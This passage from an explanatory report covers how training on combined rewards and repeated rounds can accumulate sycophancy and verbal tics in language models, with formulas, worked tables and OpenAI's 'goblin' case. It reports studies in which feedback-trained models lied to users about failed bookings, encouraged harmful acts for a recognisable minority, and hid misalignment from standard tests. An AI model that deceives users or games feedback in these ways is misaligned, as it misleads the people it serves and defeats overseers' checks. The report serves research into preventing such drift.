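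$$\text{safety persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{safety}(H \text{ only})}{\text{safety}(S \text{ only}) - \text{safety}(H \text{ only})}$$

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training ($H$) preserved the full effect of safety training ($S$), and 0 means that it preserved none. The average was 0.84. When safety training came second, it removed almost all of the helpfulness gains, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04 at two penalty strengths. The penalty cannot explain this difference, because in both orders it kept the model close to the result of the first stage during the second. Plaut has not ruled out that his helpfulness training was too weak to undo much of the safety training.

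Training unrelated to a trait can still erase most of it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to misbehave less in scenarios where a model could let someone die or copy itself elsewhere. They then fine-tuned both on ordinary instructions paired with Qwen's own answers. At the worst point, one version had lost 88% of its improvement. The other, which had first been trained on synthetic documents about the intended values, a step called midtraining, lost at most 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Scores on a hard science test recovered during the same fine-tuning, so a developer who watched only those scores would have judged the update a success.

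This kind of loss is also drift, because an update meant to improve science answers can make a model less safe even though no one trained it to be unsafe. In related experiments, de la Fuente and Conmy found that mixing the ordinary examples into the safety training from the start preserved both the behaviour and the science scores, while adding them afterwards weakened the behaviour.

Anthropic and OpenAI got different results when they tested whether the effects of midtraining survive reinforcement learning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) trained small Claude models on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, then fine-tuned them and applied reinforcement learning. The models kept their advantage over one that had not been trained on the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained one copy of a model on stories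 and articles about well-behaved AIs, another on stories and articles about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. After further training on mathematics, code and reasoning, the copies still differed on questions similar to the documents. In chat and in tasks with tools, the first two copies showed no consistent difference.

The later training may explain the disagreement. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. The documents also differed, so the cause is uncertain. How a trait is instilled may matter too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, instilled good traits through reinforcement learning and found that they held up under adversarial pressure. The Decoder reported that harmful fine-tuning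 also eroded them less.

If later training tends to reinforce traits that it rewards and weaken those it ignores, then in a model lineage repeatedly trained on user approval, each round would tend to strengthen flattery and weaken safety traits that users never notice. None of these experiments tested this, because none applied the same biased feedback repeatedly.

Further training can also hide a trait without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. After further fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers, the models behaved well on the usual tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad examples. A developer who tries to train a flaw out of a released model may therefore need to test it with prompts that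 resemble the data that caused the flaw. Restarting from a checkpoint that predates the flaw is safer, provided that the new training data does not reintroduce it.

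## Combining reward signals in a single update

A new version begins with the habits of its starting checkpoint, and reinforcement learning then makes some of them more common and others rarer, depending on the reward. Most updates use several rewards at once. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, describe the usual way to turn them into one score, a weighted sum:

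$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used seven reward signals to train models to write Python. Passing all the tests had a weight of 0.60, similarity to a reference solution 0.30, running without errors 0.25, and speed 0.20. Correct format, valid syntax and successful compilation had 0.05 each. A signal's influence depends on its weight, how much its scores vary, and what the other signals reward, so the weights alone do not show which signals matter most.

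### How much a signal counts

Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm adds up each answer's weighted rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. A signal that gives every answer about the same score has almost no effect on this push, whatever its weight.

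*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much the more variable reward dominates when rewards are added together. If two unrelated rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the combined signal that drives the update are 0.20 and 0.98. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward dominated, and the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered some prompts in simple English. A judge model chose its translations over the untrained model's only 36% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them, that figure was 69%.

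Separate normalisation also makes it easy to calculate how much adding signals dilutes each one. With $K$ unrelated signals, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the push, which is 1 for a single signal, 0.71 for two and 0.50 for four. A developer who adds three signals therefore halves the primary signal's correlation without changing its weight. If the three additions have correlations of 0.5 with each other but remain unrelated to the primary signal, its correlation drops to 0.38. Ghari and colleagues warn about this situation, in which a minority of objectives conflicts with a majority of similar ones. Normalisation can make it worse, because a signal whose scores barely differ, perhaps only because of noise, gets as much influence as one that clearly separates good answers from bad.

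Lowering the weight of a reward may not help much if the reward is easy to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Agreeing with users is also easier than being right, so a modest cut to the weight of a thumbs-up signal might achieve less than developers expect.

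### When training makes a behaviour more common

Shapira and colleagues derive an exact condition for when a reward makes a behaviour more common. For one prompt, let $g$ be 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for any other answer. If training reaches its exact optimum, the rate of the behaviour changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{kr}\right)}{\mathrm{E}\left[e^{kr}\right]}$$

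where $r$ is the reward, $k$ is the optimisation strength, and the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates with the exponentiated reward.

When optimisation is weak, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1 + kr$, and the rate at which the model accepts false premises changes by roughly $k\,p(1-p)$ times the reward gap, where $p$ is the starting rate. The direction of the change therefore depends only on the sign of the gap. If the model almost never accepts false premises, the rate changes little, because there are few such answers to reinforce.

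Under strong optimisation, the average gap may no longer predict whether agreement rises or falls, because the exponential weights rare high scores heavily. Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 5. Agreeing answers then score 0.5 less than corrections on average, so the reward seems to discourage agreement. From a starting rate of 20%, agreement falls slightly at $k=0.1$ but rises to 59% at $k=1$.

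The reward gap can come only from raters' comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias as the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins such a comparison. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the bias equals the reward gap. If it can't, a large enough bias still produces a gap in the same direction. The 60–40 vote in the Great Wall example gives a bias of 0.41. But the gap can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. If nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons and the tenth wins only 1%, agreeing answers win 54% of the time overall, yet a reward model that reproduces these choices exactly has a gap of −0.09.

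One study measured how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and three open reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

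The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts. Some of the measured gap may reflect tone, because the instructions for writing agreeing answers may also have made them more encouraging. Since the gap favoured correction on most prompts, these reward models would not make an assistant more sycophantic on every prompt.

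### Four signals that pass one by one

With several signals, the weighted gaps add up, and testing each addition separately can hide the total. Suppose a model accepts false premises 20% of the time, and the primary reward signal has a gap of −0.4 against doing so. The developer wants to add three signals, say for thumbs-up clicks, use of memory and a friendly tone, and each has a gap of +0.15. Let $k=4$, and suppose that all agreeing answers get the same reward as each other, and so do all corrections. Training then multiplies the starting odds of 0.25 by $e^{4 \times \text{total gap}}$:

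| Signals | Total gap | Rate of false agreement | Rate if the developer averages the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | −0.40 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Primary and one addition | −0.25 | 8.4% | 13.2% |
| Primary and two additions | −0.10 | 14.4% | 18.0% |
| Primary and all three | +0.05 | 23.4% | 20.8% |

Each added reward signal passes when the team tests it alongside only the primary signal, because false agreement falls from 20% to 8.4%. When the team uses all three signals together, false agreement rises to 23.4%.

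Even a team that compared each addition with the primary signal alone could miss the problem. Each one alone raises the rate by 3.6 percentage points, so the team might expect all three to bring it from 4.8% to about 16%, still below the starting 20%. But the effects add up in log-odds, so the successive increases are 3.6, 5.9 and 9.0 points, and the rate reaches about 23%. Averaging the signals, as in the last column, has the same effect as lowering $k$. It moves every rate closer to 20%, but the third addition still takes the rate above 20%.

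The gaps are invented, but the pattern matches OpenAI's early assessment that the changes in its April update had each looked beneficial but weakened the primary signal when combined. The example is also relevant to whether sycophancy in GPT-4o grew over several versions. If a developer added one signal per release and restarted from the same checkpoint each time, its successive models would have rates of 4.8%, 8.4%, 14.4% and 23.4%. The habit would accumulate across releases even though no model inherited it from its predecessor's weights or answers.

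### Users' clicks as a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, shows what a model learns from real users' clicks. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a message with a heart, and about 0.1% of messages got one. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often went to a message that closed the conversation.

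A reward model trained to predict heart reactions gave high scores to warm language and farewells. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely reduced the reward model's bias against refusals.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All of them had weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

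| Weight for hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye on every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. The 28% increase in hearts is small in absolute terms, from 100 to about 128 per 100,000 messages. The experiment is good evidence that a small weight on clicks can change a deployed model's personality even when helpfulness and safety have much larger weights. It is weaker evidence about false agreement, which is a different behaviour from warmth.

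Clicks may favour false agreement more than paid ratings do, because the person who clicks also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest in this case, since raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, but they have not tested this. In the Great Wall example, an independent rater might know the fact, but the parent believes the myth and has no reason to mark down an answer that repeats it.

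Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what can happen when user approval is the only reward. They started from a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models scored the conversations as those users might, and training reinforced the best-rated answers and discouraged the worst-rated. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

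- In therapy-style conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted to drink, steal or become violent.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, since they could not see the error.
- When users were unsure about a risky choice, it left out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it agreed with extreme views.

The researchers also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while responding appropriately to everyone else. This follows from the theory, because the reward gap can differ from prompt to prompt. A signal that discourages flattery on average can still encourage it for a recognisable minority, and a test that averages over all users may fail to detect the problem.

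Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad answers in particular situations, and they described one setting as unrealistic. Their results therefore show what a model can learn from flawed feedback, but not how often real users give such feedback. Han and colleagues worked with real users and competing rewards, and found much milder effects.

### Remedies and their costs

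The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement, and prove that it changes the trained model as little as possible. When all agreeing answers get the same reward and all corrections do too, the penalty equals the total gap, if that is positive. In the four-signal example, the penalty is 0.05, which brings the rate of agreement from 23.4% back to 20%. The primary signal alone would have reduced the rate to 4.8%, so a developer who wants that reduction needs a larger penalty of 0.45.

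Shapira and colleagues did not test this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when a reward model selected the best of several answers. The penalty depends on an automatic detector of agreement, and such detectors are unreliable at distinguishing a neutral answer from a soft endorsement. Training may then teach the model to agree in ways that the detector misses. The developer also has to know which prompts contain false beliefs, or the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

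Another option is to count a signal only when a more important one passes a threshold. Liu and colleagues tried this by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they left this to future work. In the four-signal example, false agreement would earn nothing from the three added signals if it failed the primary signal's threshold. The method doesn't help if a charming falsehood passes that threshold.

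Adding safety examples is easier, but Williams and colleagues found that it reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, which made it look safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

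None of these remedies shows whether several additions are safe together, so the developer also needs to test them jointly. Training a model on every combination quickly becomes impractical, because three additions make eight combinations and ten make 1,024. Without any training run, the developer can collect a fixed set of agreeing and correcting answers, as Shapira and colleagues did, score them with every signal, and add up the weighted gaps between the two kinds of answer after any normalisation. In the example, this would show that each addition reduces the primary signal's 0.40 margin by 0.15.

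The check works only for behaviours the team has thought of, so it would probably have missed that OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" personality favoured goblins. It can also miss rare high scores, so the team still has to test the combined model for the same behaviour. If the combined model fails, the team can retrain it repeatedly, leaving out a different addition each time. This takes one extra training run per addition and shows how much each one contributes.

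## How small shifts add up over repeated rounds

An update that shifts a behaviour by one or two percentage points looks harmless on its own. The reference model, from which the KL penalty measures distance, largely determines whether the next update adds to that shift or replaces it. Some developers use the original assistant as the reference in every round. Others use the model produced by the previous round, so the reference changes each time.

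### The formula for many rounds

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to a certain prompt. If round 1 has reward $r_1$ and optimisation strength $k_1$, its ideal result is

$$\pi_1(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{k_1 r_1(y)}}{Z_1}$$

where $Z_1$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take any candidate model $\pi$ and write out its KL divergence from $\pi_1$. After rearranging, the quantity that training maximises becomes

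$$\text{average reward} - \frac{1}{k_1}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{k_1}\log Z_1 - \frac{1}{k_1}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)$$

$Z_1$ is the same for every candidate, and the divergence on the right is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi_1$ and positive otherwise, so no other model can do better than $\pi_1$.

With a moving reference, $\pi_1$ takes the place of $\pi_0$ in round 2, so the ideal result is $\pi_1$ multiplied by $e^{k_2 r_2}$ and rescaled. But $\pi_1$ already contains $e^{k_1 r_1}$, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. After $T$ rounds,

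$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t r_t(y)\right)$$

Every past reward still counts in full, however long ago the developer used it. With a fixed reference, each round starts the calculation again from $\pi_0$, and only the latest reward remains:

$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k_T r_T(y)}$$

Suppose a developer discovers after five rounds that one reward signal has favoured flattery all along, and removes that signal. The next round will reverse the flattery if the reference is fixed. If the reference moves, the flattery stops growing but remains, and reversing it takes an opposing reward equal in total to the one that produced it.

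The formula predates chat assistants. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) showed that KL penalties in general reinforcement learning implicitly average q-values, which estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) writes out the steps for a penalty tied to the previous round's model and arrives at the same sum in the exponent. A sum of $T$ rewards is $T$ times their average, so the model follows the average reward more and more strongly. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for language models with a fixed reward, $K$ rounds with a moving reference give the same model as one round at $K$ times the strength. In the Great Wall example, ten rounds at $k=1$ would therefore raise the false answer from 30% to 96%, as would a single round at $k=10$.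 Each model stays close to the one before it, but over ten rounds the penalty is effectively only a tenth as strong.

With a fixed reference model, earlier judgements can still affect later rounds if each round's reward model is trained on all the comparisons so far, as in Meta's Llama 3 rounds and the procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But they are averaged with the newer judgements. If only the raters in round 1 favour flattery, with a reward gap of 0.3, and every round adds the same number of comparisons, the gap falls to about 0.06 by round 5.

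Developers have good reasons to change the reference model during training. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) notes that a fixed reference causes trouble when the better answer is one that the original model would almost never give. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, reset the reference every 16 training updates while teaching models mathematics, in runs of up to 1,500 updates. A single run can therefore change the reference more than 90 times, so the number of releases in a lineage is a poor guide to how often its reference has changed.

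### Five rounds from 5%

The formula becomes simple if, in each round, all answers that show a behaviour get the same reward and all other answers get the same reward as each other. Training then multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $e^{k_t \Delta_t}$, where $\Delta_t$ is the reward gap in round $t$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t \Delta_t$$

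where $p_t$ is the rate of the behaviour after round $t$. The left-hand side is the log-odds, and each round moves it by $k$ times the gap. Bai and colleagues derive the case in which the behaviour is answering correctly, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The log-odds of success then rise by $k$ at every reset, and the success rate heads for 100%. The same arithmetic applies to a behaviour nobody wants.

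In this example, a model starts out accepting false premises 5% of the time, and each round adds 0.3 to the log-odds of acceptance. A shift of this size doesn't require a strong bias among raters, who would choose the agreeing answer 57 times in 100 at $k=1$ and 52 or 53 times in 100 at $k=3$.

| Reference in each round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
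| Previous model | 5.0% | 6.6% | 8.8% | 11.5% | 14.9% | 19.1% |
| Both, weighted equally | 5.0% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| Original model | 5.0% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

In the top row, the steps grow from 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points although the bias never changes. A developer who watches only the KL divergence between consecutive models would see little of this. Measured only on whether an answer agrees, that divergence never exceeds 0.007, and the five values add up to 0.022. The divergence of the last model from the first is larger than that sum, at 0.126, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance in log-odds.

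The middle row is based on the method in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which penalises the new model for moving away from either the original model or the latest one. If a share $\alpha$ of the penalty is tied to the original, each round first shrinks the accumulated distance in log-odds by that share and then adds its own shift. The effect of earlier rewards fades, and the total levels off at $k\Delta/\alpha$. With equal shares, agreement never passes 8.8%. With a fifth of the penalty tied to the original, the ceiling is 19.1%, the level the freely moving lineage reaches in round 5.

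He and colleagues aimed to improve assistants, and their method did so on a helpfulness task. A judge model preferred the answers of an assistant trained with both penalties to the original assistant's answers 88% of the time, compared with 81% for a standard method whose KL penalty uses only the original as its reference. A developer who keeps the reference fixed to prevent shifts from accumulating may have to give up some of that improvement.

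### What accumulation requires

Small shifts add up only if they point in the same direction. If a shift of +0.3 in log-odds alternates with one of −0.3, the rate goes from 5% to 6.6% and back, returning to 5% after every even number of rounds.

Random errors add up more slowly than a constant bias. If each round moves the log-odds by 0.3 up or down at random, the total after five rounds is typically about 0.7 away from zero, compared with 1.5 for a constant bias. Vieillard and colleagues prove a performance bound in which estimation errors average out instead of accumulating, but averaging does not remove a bias that all rounds share. Random errors can also produce a run of increases by chance. When rises and falls are equally likely, two successive updates both raise the rate one time in four. This is a reason for caution about GPT-4o, where the evidence for growth covers three versions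 at most.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran an experiment in which the direction of the feedback varied. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for three rounds, using the previous model as the reference, on comparisons that a larger reward model had judged. (Their method, direct preference optimisation, learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model in between.) They then reversed a share of the judgements at random. Another model compared the results with the answers of the model before any of these rounds:

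| Judgements reversed | Win rate after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Purely random feedback left the model's quality roughly unchanged, while mostly wrong feedback lowered it in every round, by a growing amount. The row with 10% reversed feedback fits this pattern less well, because quality still fell in round 3 even though most of the feedback was right. Over-optimisation can therefore make a round worse without any bias in the labels. Fu and Xue also used win rates, which measure general quality, and did not track a particular disposition.

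Even the direction of a bias can change as the model changes. In the previous section's example, agreeing answers score less than corrections on average, but the one in ten that are charming score far more. At $k=0.1$, one round lowers the rate of agreement from 20% to 19.4%. With a moving reference and the same reward, the rate is 19.3%, 20.0% and 21.5% after the second, third and fourth rounds, and 59% after the tenth. Each round makes the charming answers a larger share of the agreeing ones, and after two rounds the average agreeing answer scores more than a correction. A developer who tested after each of the first two rounds would have recorded a small improvement both times.

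Shifts also add up only if the result of one round carries over to the next. Suppose the developer goes back to the base model after round 3, when the rate is 11.5%, and fine-tunes it on examples that no earlier assistant wrote. If those examples produce a rate of 5% again, the same biased reward raises it to 6.6% in round 4, instead of 14.9%. The reward itself can also carry changes forward, as in the previous section's example of a developer who adds one signal per release, where only the latest reward counts but it contains all the earlier additions.

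Finally, small shifts add up only if no opposing pressure is strong enough to stop them. A correcting signal half as large as the bias only halves the rate of drift, so false agreement reaches 10% after five rounds and 19.1% after ten. By contrast, Cursor's change to its reward was strong enough to stop the fall in its model's editing rate. It is a separate question whether a developer's tests would detect steps of two or three percentage points in false agreement.

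Even when all of this holds, a behaviour near 0% or 100% hardly moves at first, because the factor $p(1-p)$ that Shapira and colleagues derive is close to zero there. Five rounds that each add 0.3 to the log-odds take a behaviour from 50% to 82%, but only from 0.1% to 0.45%, or from 99% to 99.8%. At the low end the slow change is temporary, and after 20 rounds the behaviour that began at 0.1% is at 29%.

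This also makes an average over many prompts a poor basis for a forecast, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. A model that accepts false premises 5% of the time on every prompt reaches 19.1% after five rounds. A model that accepts them half the time on 10% of prompts, and never on the others, has the same average but reaches only 8.2%. A model that always accepts them on 5% of prompts, and never on the others, stays at 5%.

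### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real training usually stops earlier. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports that a penalty tied to a fixed reference pulls the log-odds back towards that reference in proportion to the distance. The weights a round began with stop mattering only once this pull balances the push of the reward. If each round covers only half the remaining distance, a developer who inherits weights but keeps the original reference will see agreement rise from 5% over several releases, which looks like accumulation but levels off at 6.6%.

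*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent recipes drop the KL penalty altogether for tasks with rule-based rewards. Nothing then ties a later round to the original model, so shifts can add up much as they do with a moving reference. According to the formula, resetting the reference only weakens the penalty, but in the paper's experiments resets also led training towards regions where small changes to the weights matter less and the reward model is more accurate. A moving reference may therefore reduce errors in the reward model while letting the raters' bias build up.

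Limited data matters most for rare behaviours, because training can strengthen an answer only if the model produces it. Shu and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt in some of their experiments. If a behaviour appears once in 1,000 answers, eight answers will contain no example of it on more than 99% of prompts, so how its frequency first changes depends largely on chance. If it does become more common, the next round is more likely to sample it. Shu and colleagues prove that drawing new answers from each updated model finds rare high-reward answers more often than drawing the same number from the original model. They were thinking of correct solutions, but the result applies equally to a rare kind of flattery that scores well. Under the ideal formula, a behaviour with a probability of exactly zero never appears. Shu and colleagues also treat imperfect optimisation and estimation errors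 as extra drift, added to the intended shift in each round.

The series from 5% to 19.1% also assumes that the reward gap stays at 0.3, but in practice the gap partly depends on the model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) stresses that the latest assistant writes the answers used to train the next reward model, as in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, so the assistant and the reward model influence each other. The multi-round formula still holds for whatever rewards the developer ends up using, but nobody can calculate the round 5 result in advance from a gap measured in round 1.

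The largest departure is probably that real models do not adjust each answer separately. All behaviours share the same weights, so training on one can change another. Bai and colleagues give a small mathematical example with two prompts, where the model succeeds half the time on one and at most once in 64 attempts on the other. Success is rewarded on both, and the ideal update would bring both to 100%. Ordinary training on this reward instead reduces success on the harder prompt to zero, because improving the easier one changes the shared weights in a way that hurts the harder one. A behaviour can therefore become less common even when every reward favours it. De la Fuente and Conmy saw safety gains disappear during ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that a behaviour can also become more common when its own reward gap is zero. A developer who finds no gap for flattery in any reward signal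 has ruled out the direct cause of accumulation, but still has to measure flattery in the trained model.

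## Training on the outputs of earlier models

A developer who restarts every round from the base model and keeps the reference model fixed can still pass on the previous version's habits if that version wrote the new model's training answers or preference pairs, or judged the new model's outputs.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented example from a deployed product is ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin". In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

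After the bigger jump with GPT-5.4, a second analysis found the words clustered among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The clustering alone does not show that training was responsible, because Nerdy's system prompt, which included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world, could also have caused it.

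OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions rose in answers with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI saw this spread during training, so the weights shared by both conditions can explain it without any reuse of earlier answers.

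GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found out why its models overused the words "goblin" and "gremlin", so its fine-tuning data still contained many uses of both. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the habit immediately. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Which links OpenAI measured

OpenAI explains the growth as a loop with five steps. Its evidence is better for the early ones:

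| Step | What OpenAI reported | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | It built the Nerdy reward for this purpose | Known from the design |
| Some rewarded answers contain the tic | Higher scores for creature words in 76.2% of datasets | Measured |
| The model produces the tic more often | Mentions rose during training | Rise measured, cause inferred |
| The model's answers become fine-tuning data | Many examples for GPT-5.5 contain the words | Words found, their source not shown |
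| The next model uses the tic even more | GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 | Rise measured, cause inferred |

GPT-5.5 may instead have learned the habit directly from its own reinforcement learning rather than from earlier models' answers. It began training before OpenAI knew about the problem, so its reinforcement learning may have included the same Nerdy reward. OpenAI could test the two explanations by training one version with the reward but without the creature examples, and another with the examples but without the reward. Its fix removed the reward and filtered the data together, so comparing later models can't establish which change mattered more.

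Bogdanovici's *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists other gaps in OpenAI's account, including the lack of absolute rates, confidence intervals, and a breakdown of how much the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data each contributed to the effect. Without absolute rates, a reader cannot tell whether a 175% rise brought the rate to one goblin in a thousand answers or one in a million.

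### Where the habit came from

OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a search of the blogger's own chats, in which "gremlin" first appears on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o. "Goblin" first appears on 27 March 2025, probably also from GPT-4o, though that conversation no longer loads. One person's chats can't establish overall rates, but they show that at least one of the words appeared in ChatGPT a year before OpenAI first noticed the pattern. Ace Linguist suspects the habit came from text on Tumblr and Reddit, where people jokingly call themselves goblins.

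An early start is compatible with OpenAI's account of the later growth, because the Nerdy reward could have amplified an existing habit.

Why the reward favoured creatures remains unexplained. OpenAI says it gave the high scores unknowingly, but does not say whether they came from human raters, written criteria or a judge model. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from just before OpenAI published its explanation, collects outsiders' guesses. The blogger Scott Alexander thought a couple of raters might have really liked this style of writing. If the judge was a language model, its preference could have come from an earlier model, and the goblins would have started earlier than anyone has traced.

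### Why a word was easier to trace than flattery

OpenAI took months to find the cause, even though it could search for the same few words in users' conversations, in answers from reinforcement learning and in fine-tuning data. Short tests could easily miss the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes a test that asked several models, ten times each, to name a creature beginning with G. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. Yet the leaderboard LM Arena had confirmed from its own traffic that "goblin" and the other words had become more common in GPT models.

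Counting phrases cannot detect false agreement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that phrase counts measure surface language, whereas finding sycophancy requires checking what the model endorsed against what the situation called for. In the Great Wall example, the charming false answer and the honest one both mention the wall and the Moon, so searching for those words would not distinguish them.

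A developer would therefore need a detector, and detectors make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of answers endorse a false belief, and a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 5.75% of all answers, and only about one in seven of those endorses a false belief. If false agreement then rises by 175%, as the use of "goblin" did, the flagged share rises from 5.75% to 7.1%. The developer could easily attribute this 23% increase to a change in what users were asking about.

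### Traits in data that show no sign of them

Even a perfect detector might not be enough, because a model can acquire a trait from examples that have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment:

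1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, such as owls.
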